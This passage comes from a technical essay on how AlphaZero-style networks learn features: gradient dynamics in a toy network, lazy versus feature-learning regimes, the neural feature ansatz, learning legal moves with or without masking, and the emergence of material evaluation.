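All four positions push u₁ up. x₂ matches the result in two positions, which push u₂ up, and contradicts it in the other two, which push u₂ down. These pushes would cancel exactly if u₂ were zero. But u₂ starts slightly above zero, so the network already predicts a little better where x₂ matches the result. The errors there are smaller, which leaves a slight downward push on u₂.

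The push on a is +0.178. With a learning rate of 0.1, two steps change the network as follows:

| Steps | u₁ | u₂ | a | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.095 | 0.518 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 0.089 | 0.551 | 0.714 |

After two steps, the hidden unit responds more than three times as strongly to the extra queen as to the irrelevant feature. The push on u₂ stays negative while u₂ is positive, so the unit becomes a material detector, although the loss contains nothing about queens. The push on a also grows from 0.178 in the first step to 0.335 in the second, because a better detector is more useful to the output.

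In real games, the player with the extra queen sometimes loses. If that player wins only three games in four and loses the rest, the mean push on u₁ in the first step falls from 0.946 to 0.448. The push keeps the same direction, but training takes longer.

Suppose the same hidden unit also feeds a policy head that chooses between exchanging pieces and avoiding exchanges. The probability of an exchange is σ(b·h), with b = 0.5. If the search always recommends exchanging when the player is a queen ahead and never when a queen behind, the policy head adds 0.244 to the push on u₁, bringing the total to about 1.19, and adds very little to the push on u₂. If b starts at −0.5 instead, the policy head pushes u₁ down by 0.256, but the value head's upward push is larger, so u₁ still rises. Training also pushes b up, so b eventually becomes positive and both heads then push u₁ up.

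### What determines which features form

Backpropagation computed the derivatives in this example but did not select material. Any other method that computed them correctly would have produced the same two steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. Backpropagation is only part of the learning rule, and changing the architecture, data or task also changes what the hidden unit learns.

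If the data contain only the positions (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), both weights receive a push of 0.891 at the first step and stay equal from then on. The network eventually predicts these results well, but its hidden unit responds equally to the extra queen and the irrelevant feature. If z = x₂ instead, the two columns of the table swap and the unit becomes a detector for x₂.

Larger networks learn from coincidences in the data in the same way. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network to tell trucks from planes after adding a small star to the corner of each photograph, gold for trucks and black for planes. The network relied on the star alone. Another network recognised lipstick in portraits with 90.79% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's reduced its accuracy by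 only 3.66 percentage points, but replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, to just above chance. In chess, a feature that accompanies winning positions in self-play games without causing the wins could gain weight for the same reason.

The learning rate also affects which features form. McGrath and colleagues started with a rate of 0.2 and divided it by ten after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. After the last cut, the same derivative changes a weight one ten-thousandth as much as it did at the start. A feature that first becomes useful this late has much less opportunity to grow.

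### Why features are reused and positions are not memorised

The training data make storing individual positions an inefficient way for the network to lower its loss. A network with many millions of weights could in principle do this, using units that each respond to only one position and move the outputs towards that position's labels.

AlphaZero's original run played 44 million games and took 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions each. McGrath and colleagues' run kept at most 30 positions per game on average. If the original run kept 30, each stored position was used only about twice in training. A unit that responds to a single position would then receive a gradient from it about twice in the whole run, each time averaged with the gradients from 4,095 other positions. A feature that occurs in a tenth of all positions receives gradients from about 410 positions in every batch.

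The penalty on large weights adds to this difference. The derivative of c‖θ‖² is 2cθ, so each training step pulls every weight towards zero, even if no position in the batch depends on it. Frequent updates restore the weights that support a common feature, but weights that serve only one position shrink until that position is sampled again. New games also replace old ones in the buffer, so a memorized position helps only if it occurs again, while a detector for hanging pieces (pieces that can be captured without loss) also helps in new positions.

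Specific knowledge about openings can still be worth storing in the network's weights, because every game begins from the same position and many games share their first moves. A network could also learn to recognise a game from its similar positions and recall who won it. The limit on positions per game reduces this risk.

A network trained on a small, fixed set of examples can memorise them before it learns to generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. It suggests that the early fit can come from nearly unchanged features that generalise poorly, and the later improvement from more structured ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced this effect with 553 photographs of planes and trucks, again with a star whose colour gave the answer. Their network reached nearly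 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 80% on the test images. With further training, its first layer gave more weight to the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. AlphaZero's training data change constantly, which leaves less opportunity for a long phase of memorising, though this is inferred from how the training works, not measured.

### Feature learning and lazy training

Networks can also reduce their loss while their hidden features hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. Write f(w) for the network's predictions with weights w, and w₀ for the random starting weights. In lazy training, the predictions follow the approximation

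f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + Df(w₀)(w − w₀)

from beginning to end, where Df(w₀) is the matrix of derivatives at the start. The network then behaves like a weighted sum of fixed, random features, and training only finds the weights of that sum. The alternative is feature learning, or the "rich" regime, in which the hidden features themselves adapt to the task.

The invented network can't fit its data if its feature is fixed. If u₁ and u₂ stay at 0.1 and only a can change, h is zero whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. The prediction in those two positions is then 0 for any value of a, so the mean squared error can't fall below 0.5. A wide network with many fixed random features can usually still fit its training data, but it may need far more examples to do well on new data.

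Earlier theory had found lazy behaviour in extremely wide networks. Chizat and colleagues showed that the cause is the scale of the network's output. If a large constant multiplies it, tiny weight changes are enough to correct the predictions, and training ends before the features have changed much. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, dividing the sum of the units by √m leads to lazy training as m grows, but dividing it by m does not. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise explains that infinite width alone does not make a network lazy, and that non-lazy networks of infinite width can perform better.

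In Chizat and colleagues' experiments, networks with large starting weights fitted the training data as well as others but did worse on new data. Convolutional networks for images also got worse as their training became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

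*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared the two regimes on exclusive-or, the "exactly one of two" rule on which the linear probe failed in an earlier example. The training data left out part of the input range, and only the networks in the rich regime gave correct answers in that part. They had learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, as the invented network does with x₂, while the lazy networks mixed all inputs at random.

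More recent work treats the regimes as the ends of a continuous scale. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the sizes of the starting weights in the different layers determine where a network falls on this scale, and an intermediate setting generalises best for some tasks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that noise in the training labels drives a simple kind of network, one without ReLUs, out of the lazy regime by gradually shrinking its first-layer weights. AlphaZero's labels are noisy too, but its network uses ReLUs, so the proof does not automatically apply to it.

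More feature learning can make a network forget more of what it learned earlier when its training data change. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found this in residual networks trained on one group of images after another. Forgetting may be a smaller problem for AlphaZero because its self-play data change gradually as the program improves, and basic facts, such as the advantage of an extra queen, remain true throughout.

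### The average gradient outer product

The theory of lazy training distinguishes networks whose features change from those whose features do not, but it does not specify what the features change into. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that each layer gives more weight to the inputs that most influence the network's output.

They express this with two matrices. If W holds the weights of a layer, the feature matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer responds to each input and to each pair of inputs. Its diagonal entry for an input is the sum of the squared weights on that input. The other matrix is the average gradient outer product,

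G = (1/n) Σₙ ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ

where ∇f(xₙ) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each of the layer's inputs in example n. A diagonal entry of G is the average squared derivative for one input, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets as that input's importance. The claim, called the neural feature ansatz, is that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to G or to some power of it. An ansatz is an assumed form that researchers adopt because it works, before anyone has derived it.

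In the invented network, the diagonal entries of WᵀW are u₁² and u₂². They start equal, and after two steps the entry for the extra queen is about ten times the other. The diagonal entries of G have the same ratio, but this doesn't support the ansatz, because the two matrices are always proportional when there is only one hidden unit. The ansatz is nontrivial only for layers with several units.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it on networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to convolutions by taking derivatives with respect to the small patches that each filter processes. After training, most correlations exceeded 0.9 in well-known image networks, including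 residual networks like AlphaZero's. The correlations were lower before training. Their proof, however, covers only the first step of training from weights of zero.

A correlation between two matrices in a finished network does not show that one produced the other, so it is informative that the same principle works without backpropagation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' Recursive Feature Machine fits a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples and learns no features. It then computes G, uses it to rescale the inputs, and repeats. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 85.10% for this method on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.71% for the same kernel without rescaling. Beaglehole and colleagues' version for images developed edge detectors similar to those in the first layer of convolutional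 networks. One reason may be that G depends mostly on the task. According to *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024), the matrix for a learned predictor resembles that of the true function after surprisingly few examples.

### Objections to the ansatz

The match between the matrices is rarely perfect. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that it depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for networks of L layers without ReLUs or similar functions, given either certain conditions on the starting weights or a penalty on large weights. For these networks, the correct power of G is 1/L, so it changes with depth.

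The ansatz can fail in a ReLU network even when the network makes no errors. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a network with one hidden unit per input computes exactly. No unit combines the two inputs, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are zero. But the output depends on both inputs when both are positive, so the off-diagonal entries of G are not zero, and no power of G is proportional to WᵀW. Tansley and colleagues also point out that adding a constant to a network's output makes every prediction wrong but leaves G unchanged, so a network whose G closely matches that of the true function may still predict badly.

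Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the ansatz with a formula that follows from the derivatives themselves. The derivative of the loss for a layer's weights is the average of the error multiplied by the input, as shown above, plus λW from the penalty on large weights. When training has converged, the total is zero. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σₙ (∇ₕℓₙ)h(xₙ)ᵀ

where h(xₙ) is the layer's input in example n and ∇ₕℓₙ is the error at that input. The formula weights features by their effect on the loss, whereas G considers only their effect on the output.

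To separate the two, Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a task with the target 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. In nearly all the examples, x₃ and x₄ were zero. Small changes to x₁ and x₂ therefore dominated G, but the network needed its largest weights for x₃ and x₄, which mattered in the few remaining examples. The similarity between the feature matrix and G was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula. Chess also has features, such as stalemate, that are rarely relevant but decisive when they are, and an average over positions could understate them in the same way.

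The new formula requires a penalty on large weights, which AlphaZero has, and holds only at convergence. In Boix-Adsera and colleagues' image networks, the two sides of the equation correlated poorly for most of the training and matched only near the end. AlphaZero's self-play data keep changing and its training stops after a fixed number of steps, so it may never converge. Simon and colleagues list the neural feature ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. This description is fair, because the ansatz holds in many networks but has known exceptions.

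### Evidence from game networks

The experiments on lazy training and the average gradient outer product described here used tables of data, images, arithmetic and artificial functions. The evidence for game-playing networks is less direct and mainly concerns whether hidden features change at all.

In fully lazy training, a network's activations would barely change, so linear probes would score about the same at every checkpoint. But McGrath and colleagues' probes could predict the difference in piece counts only after training, so the activations must have changed. Lovering and colleagues' Hex agents came to represent the board's layout late in training, which is also hard to reconcile with fixed features. Both results suggest feature learning, though neither measures how far the networks were from the lazy regime.

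They also do not test whether the features changed in the way that Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose. The saved checkpoints of a chess network would allow such a test. Each filter in AlphaZero's trunk reads 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers, so the feature matrix of a convolution has 2,304 rows and columns. Researchers could compare this matrix with the average gradient outer product over a sample of positions. Doing this separately for the value output and the move scores would also show which of the two each layer's filters match more closely.

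## How the network learns which moves are possible

AlphaZero's network receives no list of legal moves, but its search explores only legal ones. The search outputs a set of move probabilities, π, in which every illegal move has a probability of zero, and training brings the policy head's output closer to π. Learning where each piece can go therefore reduces the network's loss, provided that the training code includes illegal moves in the loss.

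### The cost of illegal moves

Before training, the policy head spreads its probability roughly evenly over its 4,672 outputs. Every move then has about the same log probability, so the policy part of the loss is about ln 4,672 ≈ 8.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whatever move probabilities the search produces. Spreading the probability evenly over only the legal moves, of which there are typically about 30, would reduce this loss by 5.05 nats, to ln 30 ≈ 3.40, without distinguishing good moves from bad ones. By comparison, the value head's squared error is at most about 1 while its predictions are close to zero.

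Let m be the total probability that the policy head gives to legal moves, and let qᵢ = pᵢ/m be the share of that total that goes to move i. Since the search's probabilities add up to 1, the policy loss splits into two terms:

−πᵀ log p = −ln m − πᵀ log q

The term −ln m depends only on how much probability goes to illegal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, m starts at 30/4,672 ≈ 0.0064, so −ln m starts at 5.05. The term falls to 0.69 when half the probability is on legal moves and to 0.01 when 99% is.

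The gradient shrinks in the same way. The error at a move's score is pᵢ − πᵢ, which is just pᵢ for an illegal move. At the start, each of the 4,642 illegal moves has an error of only about 0.0002, but their errors add up to 0.994. Once the policy head gives illegal moves a total probability of 1%, their errors add up to 0.01.

Different parts of the reduction in policy loss require different knowledge. The table shows the policy loss for the starting position in chess when the policy head spreads its probability evenly over smaller and smaller sets of moves.

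| Moves that share the probability | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 4,672 | 8.45 |
| Those that are legal in at least some position | 1,858 | 7.53 |
| Those that also start from one of the player's own pieces | 412 | 6.02 |
| Those that also match how that piece moves on an otherwise empty board | 92 | 4.52 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 3.00 |

Narrowing the 4,672 candidate moves to 1,858 requires no information about the pieces. Reducing those to 92 requires the type of piece on each move's starting square, and reducing the 92 to 20 requires information about which pieces block the way.

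A move gets a zero in π if it is illegal or if it is legal but none of the search's 800 simulations tried it. In a single position, an untried blunder and an illegal move therefore have the same target. Their targets differ only over many positions, because the search sometimes tries moves like the blunder and never tries an illegal one. Strictly speaking, the policy head learns which moves the search tries. These moves match the legal moves most closely at the start of training, when the search has little basis for favoring any move and, in a position with 30 legal moves, gives each about 27 simulations.

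### Masking

The signal disappears if the training code removes, or "masks", illegal moves before it computes the policy loss. The softmax then covers only legal moves, so m is always 1 and the score of an illegal move has no effect on the loss. With 30 legal moves, an untrained network's loss is 3.40 instead of 8.45.

Programmers disagree about which method is better. Timeroot (2018), in *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*, complained that an open-source AlphaZero implementation trained the probability of invalid moves towards zero, which would make the network's output for a move depend on how often it is legal as well as how good it is. Timeroot instead subtracted 1,000 from the score of every invalid move before the softmax. Setting the probabilities of invalid moves to zero after the softmax is not enough unless the code also rescales the others, because training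 would still have to shift probability from illegal moves to legal ones. Timeroot's modified copy seemed to learn several times faster, but the post includes no measurements.

Leela used the unmasked method in 2018. When Hanan (2018) asked on Leela's forum, in *Learning to favor legal moves*, whether the network gets better at choosing legal moves, the developer Alexander Lyashuk replied that training gave illegal moves a target of zero. As a result, the network gave them so little probability that the search would likely ignore most of them even without a mask. Another participant, Trevor G, pointed out that with masking, the score of a rarely legal move gets few direct corrections and may be unreliable when the move does become legal. His small experiments with Othello and Connect Four gave some support to both methods, though he warned that the results might not apply to Leela.

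Training probably also lowered the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gave to illegal moves. The loss formula that Silver and colleagues published contains no mask to exclude those moves. The pseudocode that accompanied the 2018 journal article likewise computes the loss over all move scores and excludes illegal moves only in the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), a paper by several of AlphaZero's developers, also describes the mask as part of the search.

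A remark by McGrath and colleagues about their training run fits this account. The buffer at first holds only positions from completely random games, at least 30,000 of them, and training draws as many positions as the buffer holds in fewer than 250 steps. They write that the network begins to put most of its weight on legal moves by learning from these random games. A masked loss would not directly train it to do so.

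McGrath and colleagues don't report how much probability the network puts on legal moves, and readers can't work it out from the plots of opening moves. In those plots, four particular replies to 1. e4 together get 20% of an untrained network's probability. That is what they would get if the plotted probability were split evenly among Black's 20 legal replies, so the plots must show each move's share of the legal total. Researchers could easily measure this directly by adding up the policy head's probabilities for illegal moves, before any masking, at each checkpoint.

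The programmer chrisw (2018) objected in *Policy training in Alpha Zero, LC0* that AlphaZero's network does not learn from nothing. Its input contains no moves, but the non-zero entries in the target π show how the pieces move. This is a fair description of how the information reaches the network, and Silver and colleagues never claimed that the search worked without the rules.

A network trained with a mask would still have reasons to compute how pieces move. In the same discussion, a programmer called trulses reported training chess networks with and without a mask. Both methods produced first-layer filters that looked like maps of attacked squares, and he noticed no difference in playing strength. His report is informal, but the result is plausible because even a policy head that only ranks legal moves has to distinguish a capture from a retreat, and the value head can use information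 about attacks.

### How local filters compute a long move

For each starting square, the policy head needs information on which piece stands there, which directions it moves in and how far the path is clear. The piece type is in the input, but a 3×3 convolution covers only a square and its neighbours, so computing how far a bishop can go takes several layers.

An invented procedure shows that such filters are sufficient. Let E(q) be 1 if square q is empty and 0 if it is occupied or beyond the edge of the board. Let q + d be the next square in a direction d, such as diagonally up and to the right. Let Fₙ(q) be 1 if the next n squares from q in that direction are all empty, and 0 otherwise. Then

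F₁(q) = E(q + d)

Fₙ(q) = ReLU(E(q + d) + Fₙ₋₁(q + d) − 1)

The second formula gives 1 only if the neighbouring square and the n − 1 squares beyond it are all empty. It uses only numbers from the neighbouring square, so one convolution followed by a ReLU can compute it.

Suppose a white bishop stands on c1 and a knight on f4, with d2 and e3 empty. F₁ is 0 on e3 because the knight occupies the next square. The next convolution sets F₂ to 0 on d2, and the one after sets F₃ to 0 on c1. F₂ is still 1 on c1, so the bishop can move to d2 or e3. If the knight is black, the bishop can also capture it.

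In this procedure, the first layer computes E. The longest diagonal move covers seven squares, so F₇ takes seven more convolutions. Each later layer is a residual block with two convolutions, so F₇ is ready by layer 5. No procedure could finish before layer 4, because that is the first layer whose activations can depend on a square seven steps away. It is not known whether AlphaZero's network uses these formulas.

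Some rules also depend on where a piece stands. Silver and colleagues mention that pawns may advance two squares only from the second rank and promote only on the eighth, and that castling differs between the two sides of the board. A filter has the same weights on every square, so it cannot apply a special rule to the second rank directly. But the network can locate the second rank from the edge of the board if the convolutions treat everything beyond the edge as zero, as they usually do. A convolution then produces different numbers on the first rank than further up the board, and the next convolution can pass this difference on to the second rank.

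### Move patterns in the activations

McGrath and colleagues found signs of this gradual computation in 36 recurring patterns per layer, which they obtained from 10,000 positions by non-negative matrix factorisation. For 50 randomly chosen positions, they drew each pattern's strength on every square over a picture of the board.

Some patterns correspond to the player's diagonal moves, and others to the opponent's. In layer 1, these patterns cover only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network needs several blocks to calculate moves.

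The opening convolution and the first residual block together reach exactly three squares, which is further than a single 3×3 convolution can reach. Layer 1 in the factorisation is therefore probably the first residual block.

A more elaborate pattern in layer 3 is stronger on a square when more opposing pieces can move there. This count would help the network judge exchanges, because a player who captures on a square needs to know how many pieces can recapture. Another pattern seems to mark the player's possible moves, with higher values for better ones, such as capturing an undefended queen on d2. The policy head's target also reflects both which moves are possible and how good they are.

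For single activations, McGrath and colleagues computed the covariance between activation i in layer l and the input z⁰:

cov(zᵢˡ, z⁰) = E[zᵢˡz⁰] − E[zᵢˡ]E[z⁰]

where E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. The covariance is positive for a piece on a particular square if the activation tends to be higher when that piece is there.

Most of the layer-1 activations examined respond to particular arrangements of pieces, but a few respond to a type of movement. One is high when a bishop or queen stands on a certain square near e4, and another when an opposing rook or queen stands on e5. These activations group pieces by how they move, which is a natural first step towards computing moves. A weighted sum of the bishop and queen planes is enough to produce such a group.

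Other activations preserve the input. For example, one activation on e4 is high when the opponent has pawns in the centre, and this holds from layer 1 to layer 20. McGrath and colleagues point out that the positions of the pieces must still be available at the end of the trunk, because the policy head needs them to assign probability to legal moves.

Researchers made these interpretations by looking at pictures and recognising patterns. McGrath and colleagues call them provisional until somebody validates them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input. In a ChessBase article, McGrath said the researchers did not know how the patterns relate to one another.

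### Checks and pins

A piece with a clear path may still have no legal move, because a player's move must not leave their own king in check. Suppose the white king is on e1, a white knight on e4 and a black rook on e8, with nothing else on that file. The knight is pinned, because moving it would expose the king to the rook. To recognise the pin, the network has to combine two clear lines that meet at the knight, one from the king and one from the rook. The direction of the pin also matters, because a white rook pinned on e4 could still move along the file.

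A check can restrict the moves of pieces anywhere on the board. If a rook on h8 checks the white king on h1, a pawn on a2 can no longer advance, because advancing neither blocks the check nor captures the rook. An activation in the middle of the h-file can depend on both the rook and the king from layer 3 onwards. If the network detects the check there, passing this information to a2, seven files away, takes another four residual blocks. The trunk has enough layers for this, but the process takes more layers than computing the pawn's ordinary moves.

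Other rules add conditions. A king cannot move to an attacked square, and a king in check from a rook cannot retreat along the rook's line, because moving exposes the square the king was shielding. The king cannot castle while in check or across an attacked square. An en passant capture removes two pawns from the same rank at once, which can expose the king.

The training signal for these refinements is also weaker. If a position has 30 moves that obey the rules of piece movement but a check leaves only 3 of them legal, a policy head that ignores the check and treats all 30 equally has m = 0.1, which adds 2.30 nats to its loss. If one position in twenty has a check like this, recognising checks lowers the average loss by about 0.12 nats. When a pinned knight makes 5 of the 30 moves illegal, ignoring the pin adds only 0.18 nats, and only positions with such a pin are affected. Learning how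 the pieces move lowers the loss by several nats in almost every position.

When the policy head gives probability to illegal moves, the error does no direct harm in AlphaZero's games, because the search removes those moves before it uses the probabilities. Only the training loss penalises the error.

### What the probes found

McGrath and colleagues probed for concepts that cover parts of the set of legal moves, but not for the full set. These concepts include whether the player to move is in check, whether a given type of piece is pinned, whether a side can give check or capture the queen, and whether it can capture something on one of eight selected squares.

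In the trained network, the probe scores for check, queen captures and Stockfish's threat evaluation rise over the first layers. McGrath and colleagues attribute this rise to the network's local filters. In the earliest layers, a probe can predict a capture only if the attacking piece is close to the queen, and captures from further away become predictable later. The score for threats falls sharply in later layers, although the high scores for queen captures suggest that the network does compute attacks.

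Accuracy for mate threats keeps rising through the whole trunk. A mate threat exists when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. A checkmate is a check to which the other side has no legal reply, so identifying mate threats exactly requires working out legal moves in a position that has not yet occurred. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. However, a probe could also partly predict mate threats from simpler signs of danger, such as an exposed king, so high accuracy does not prove that the network checks every reply. Showing that it looks several moves ahead requires other evidence, which a later section discusses.

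Mobility is Stockfish's score for attacked squares, not a count of legal moves. It belongs to a group of concepts that includes king safety and threats. At about 32,000 training steps, probes of some layers began to predict many of these concepts accurately. The value head also began to depend on mobility relatively late. These results don't measure how well the network distinguishes legal from illegal moves.

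### MuZero: a search without the rules

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced as a successor to AlphaZero, is a harder test of whether a network can learn which moves are legal. It masks illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, which is the actual position on the board. Deeper in the tree, MuZero has no board and no copy of the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and another part updates this list for each simulated move.

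Each training example starts from a real position and gives the network the next five moves of that game. After each move, training compares the network's policy output with the probabilities the search produced at that point in the game. Those probabilities are zero for illegal moves, so the network has to learn which moves will be possible up to five moves later. Schrittwieser and colleagues say they can omit the mask inside the tree because the network "rapidly learns" not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

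If MuZero's network gave much probability to illegal moves, the search would use many of its simulations on positions that cannot arise. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20, so the remaining illegal moves cannot have weakened it much.

Illegal moves still occur in MuZero's search. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined this search in Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, by decoding the hidden states back into boards. Some branches of the search tree placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game had ended. The share of positions beyond the end of the game grew as the real game approached its end and as the number of simulations increased. The search method helps to explain this, because it favours moves with a high policy probability at first but tries low-probability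 moves more often as it runs more simulations. A small probability on an illegal move therefore has more effect in a long search.

MuZero continues past the end of a game partly by design. Its search does not stop at finished games, and its network learns in training to keep predicting the same result afterward. Placing a stone on an occupied point, however, is an error about the rules. MuZero plays at a superhuman level despite such errors.

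*Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a MuZero-like program that learns to predict the legal moves directly. The paper argues that relying on low policy probabilities to avoid illegal moves works for MuZero's search, which concentrates on promising moves, but not for planning methods that explore moves in a different order or evaluate all the successors of a position. A separate legality output also distinguishes illegal moves from legal blunders, which can both have a target of zero in π.

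### Othello-GPT: a network trained only on legal moves

AlphaZero's training reflects both which moves are legal and which are strong. Othello-GPT, introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), shows what a network learns from legality alone. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it predicts the next move in a game from the moves so far. Its main version was trained on games of random legal moves. Every legal move is equally likely in these games, so the best prediction gives all of them the same probability. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts this objective with AlphaZero's, which rewards moves that help to win.

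Training reduced the rate at which Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on championship games. Expert games are less informative about the rules because strong players avoid many legal moves, but the championship data set was also much smaller, which may explain part of the difference. AlphaZero's training targets similarly become less informative about the rules as its search becomes more selective.

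The low error rate did not come from memorising games. *Emergent World Representations* also trained a version on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with that move. None of these sequences were in its training data, but its error rate was only 0.02%.

To find out how Othello-GPT does this, researchers fitted probes that predict the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations. They then edited the activations so that the probe predicted a different colour for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network's predictions changed accordingly, even for boards that no legal game can produce. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the resulting account as a two-step procedure in which the network first updates its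 representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. AlphaZero's network receives the board as input, so only the second step has a counterpart there.

According to the same paper, a linear representation of the board appears even in a one-layer transformer and becomes stronger with depth. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained several existing language models on Othello and also tested them on predicting two moves in a row, which is harder because the second move must be legal on the board as changed by the first prediction. It concluded that the models learn the layout of the board.

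Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT learned the rules or a large collection of local heuristics. The board edits show that the network uses a representation of the board, but not how it works out the legal moves from it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argued that the network combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* partly supports this view. It found that short rules about the board accurately describe roughly half of the units in one layer, including units that detect when a move along a particular diagonal becomes legal. When the researchers switched off the units for a particular pattern, the network's predictions worsened much more for legal moves that depended on that pattern than for others.

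The rules of Othello make the two views hard to separate. A move is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs. A complete set of detectors for such lines on every square would implement the rule exactly, even though each detector covers only a small part of the board. The difference between rules and heuristics then depends on how complete the set is and whether the network applies the same computation everywhere.

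Othello-GPT's architecture doesn't make it treat different squares alike, so it may have to learn the same line pattern separately for each part of the board. AlphaZero's convolutions apply every filter to all 64 squares, so its trunk is less likely to learn a collection of rules that each work on only a few squares, although this is only an inference from the architecture.

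## How the network learns what pieces are worth

The network has to compute which moves are legal, but it can get the number of pieces almost directly from the piece planes. It still has to learn from the results of games and the search's choice of moves how much an extra rook or pawn improves a player's chances.

McGrath and colleagues probed for several measures of material that are easy to confuse:

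| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Piece count | The number of pieces a player has |
| Simple material | 1 for each pawn, 3 for each knight or bishop, 5 for each rook and 9 for each queen |
| Stockfish's material score | Piece values that change with the phase of the game, plus terms that depend on the position |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | A comparison of how many pieces of each type the two players have, which rewards, for example, two bishops over a bishop and a knight |

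The first two exist both for each player and as a difference between the players. The Stockfish scores are always differences here, and in the trained network they behave differently from simple material.

### From two counts to one difference

Probes can recover each player's material even from a network with random weights. Random layers preserve most of the information in the input, and a weighted sum of enough of their outputs can still recover a count. The number of moves played, which is part of the input, probably helps too. Each player's material falls as the game goes on, so a probe can estimate it fairly well from the move number alone. The move number is of little use for estimating the difference in material between the players, because both counts fall together.

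Sparse probes can predict the difference well only once training has produced a compact encoding of it. Its score then rises with depth.

Convolutions can compute the material balance in a simple way, although nobody has shown that AlphaZero's network does it like this. A filter in the first layer could compute the signed value of the piece on each square, such as +5 for the player's own rook and −9 for the opposing queen. The filter would also need to add a constant, such as 9, because ReLU would otherwise set the negative values to zero. Later filters could add up the values on neighbouring squares and cover the whole board by layer 3 or 4.

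Partial sums help a probe even before the network computes the full total. Nine activations, each holding the total for a 3×3 block, are enough to cover the board, so a probe would need nine weights instead of several hundred. The difference in material would therefore become gradually easier to predict from layer to layer.

The value head could add up the material on the board by itself, because one of its layers has a separate weight for each square. The policy head needs the trunk to compute this total more than the value head does. It scores a move from the activations around the starting square, but whether a player should exchange rooks can depend on who has more material on the other side of the board. For the material balance to influence such choices, the trunk must first spread it to every square.

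### Why Stockfish's material scores peak early

In well-trained networks, the probe scores for Stockfish's material, imbalance and threats peak at an early layer and then fall steeply. McGrath and colleagues call the material measure here "piece count difference", but in their list of concepts they define it as Stockfish's phase-dependent score. The distinction matters because the simple material difference becomes easier to predict in deeper layers.

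McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities as intermediate results, which later layers either discard or encode in a form that a linear probe cannot read. They add that the quantities probably do not feed directly into the policy or the value, and warn that researchers who examine only a network's last layer may miss important information.

An activation in a residual network stays much the same until a later block changes it, so the network has to learn to discard a number stored there. Training would favour this if the later layers could put the activation to better use.

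The network may combine material with other advantages into an overall assessment of the position, which could make material harder to predict from later layers. In a hypothetical example, an early layer has one activation for material, M, and another for king safety, K, which vary independently and by equal amounts. A later layer has only their sum, E = M + K. A linear probe on the early layer predicts M perfectly, with an r² of 1, but the best linear prediction of M from E has an r² of 0.5, even though a change in M still changes E by the same amount. With three such components in the sum, r² would be one third.

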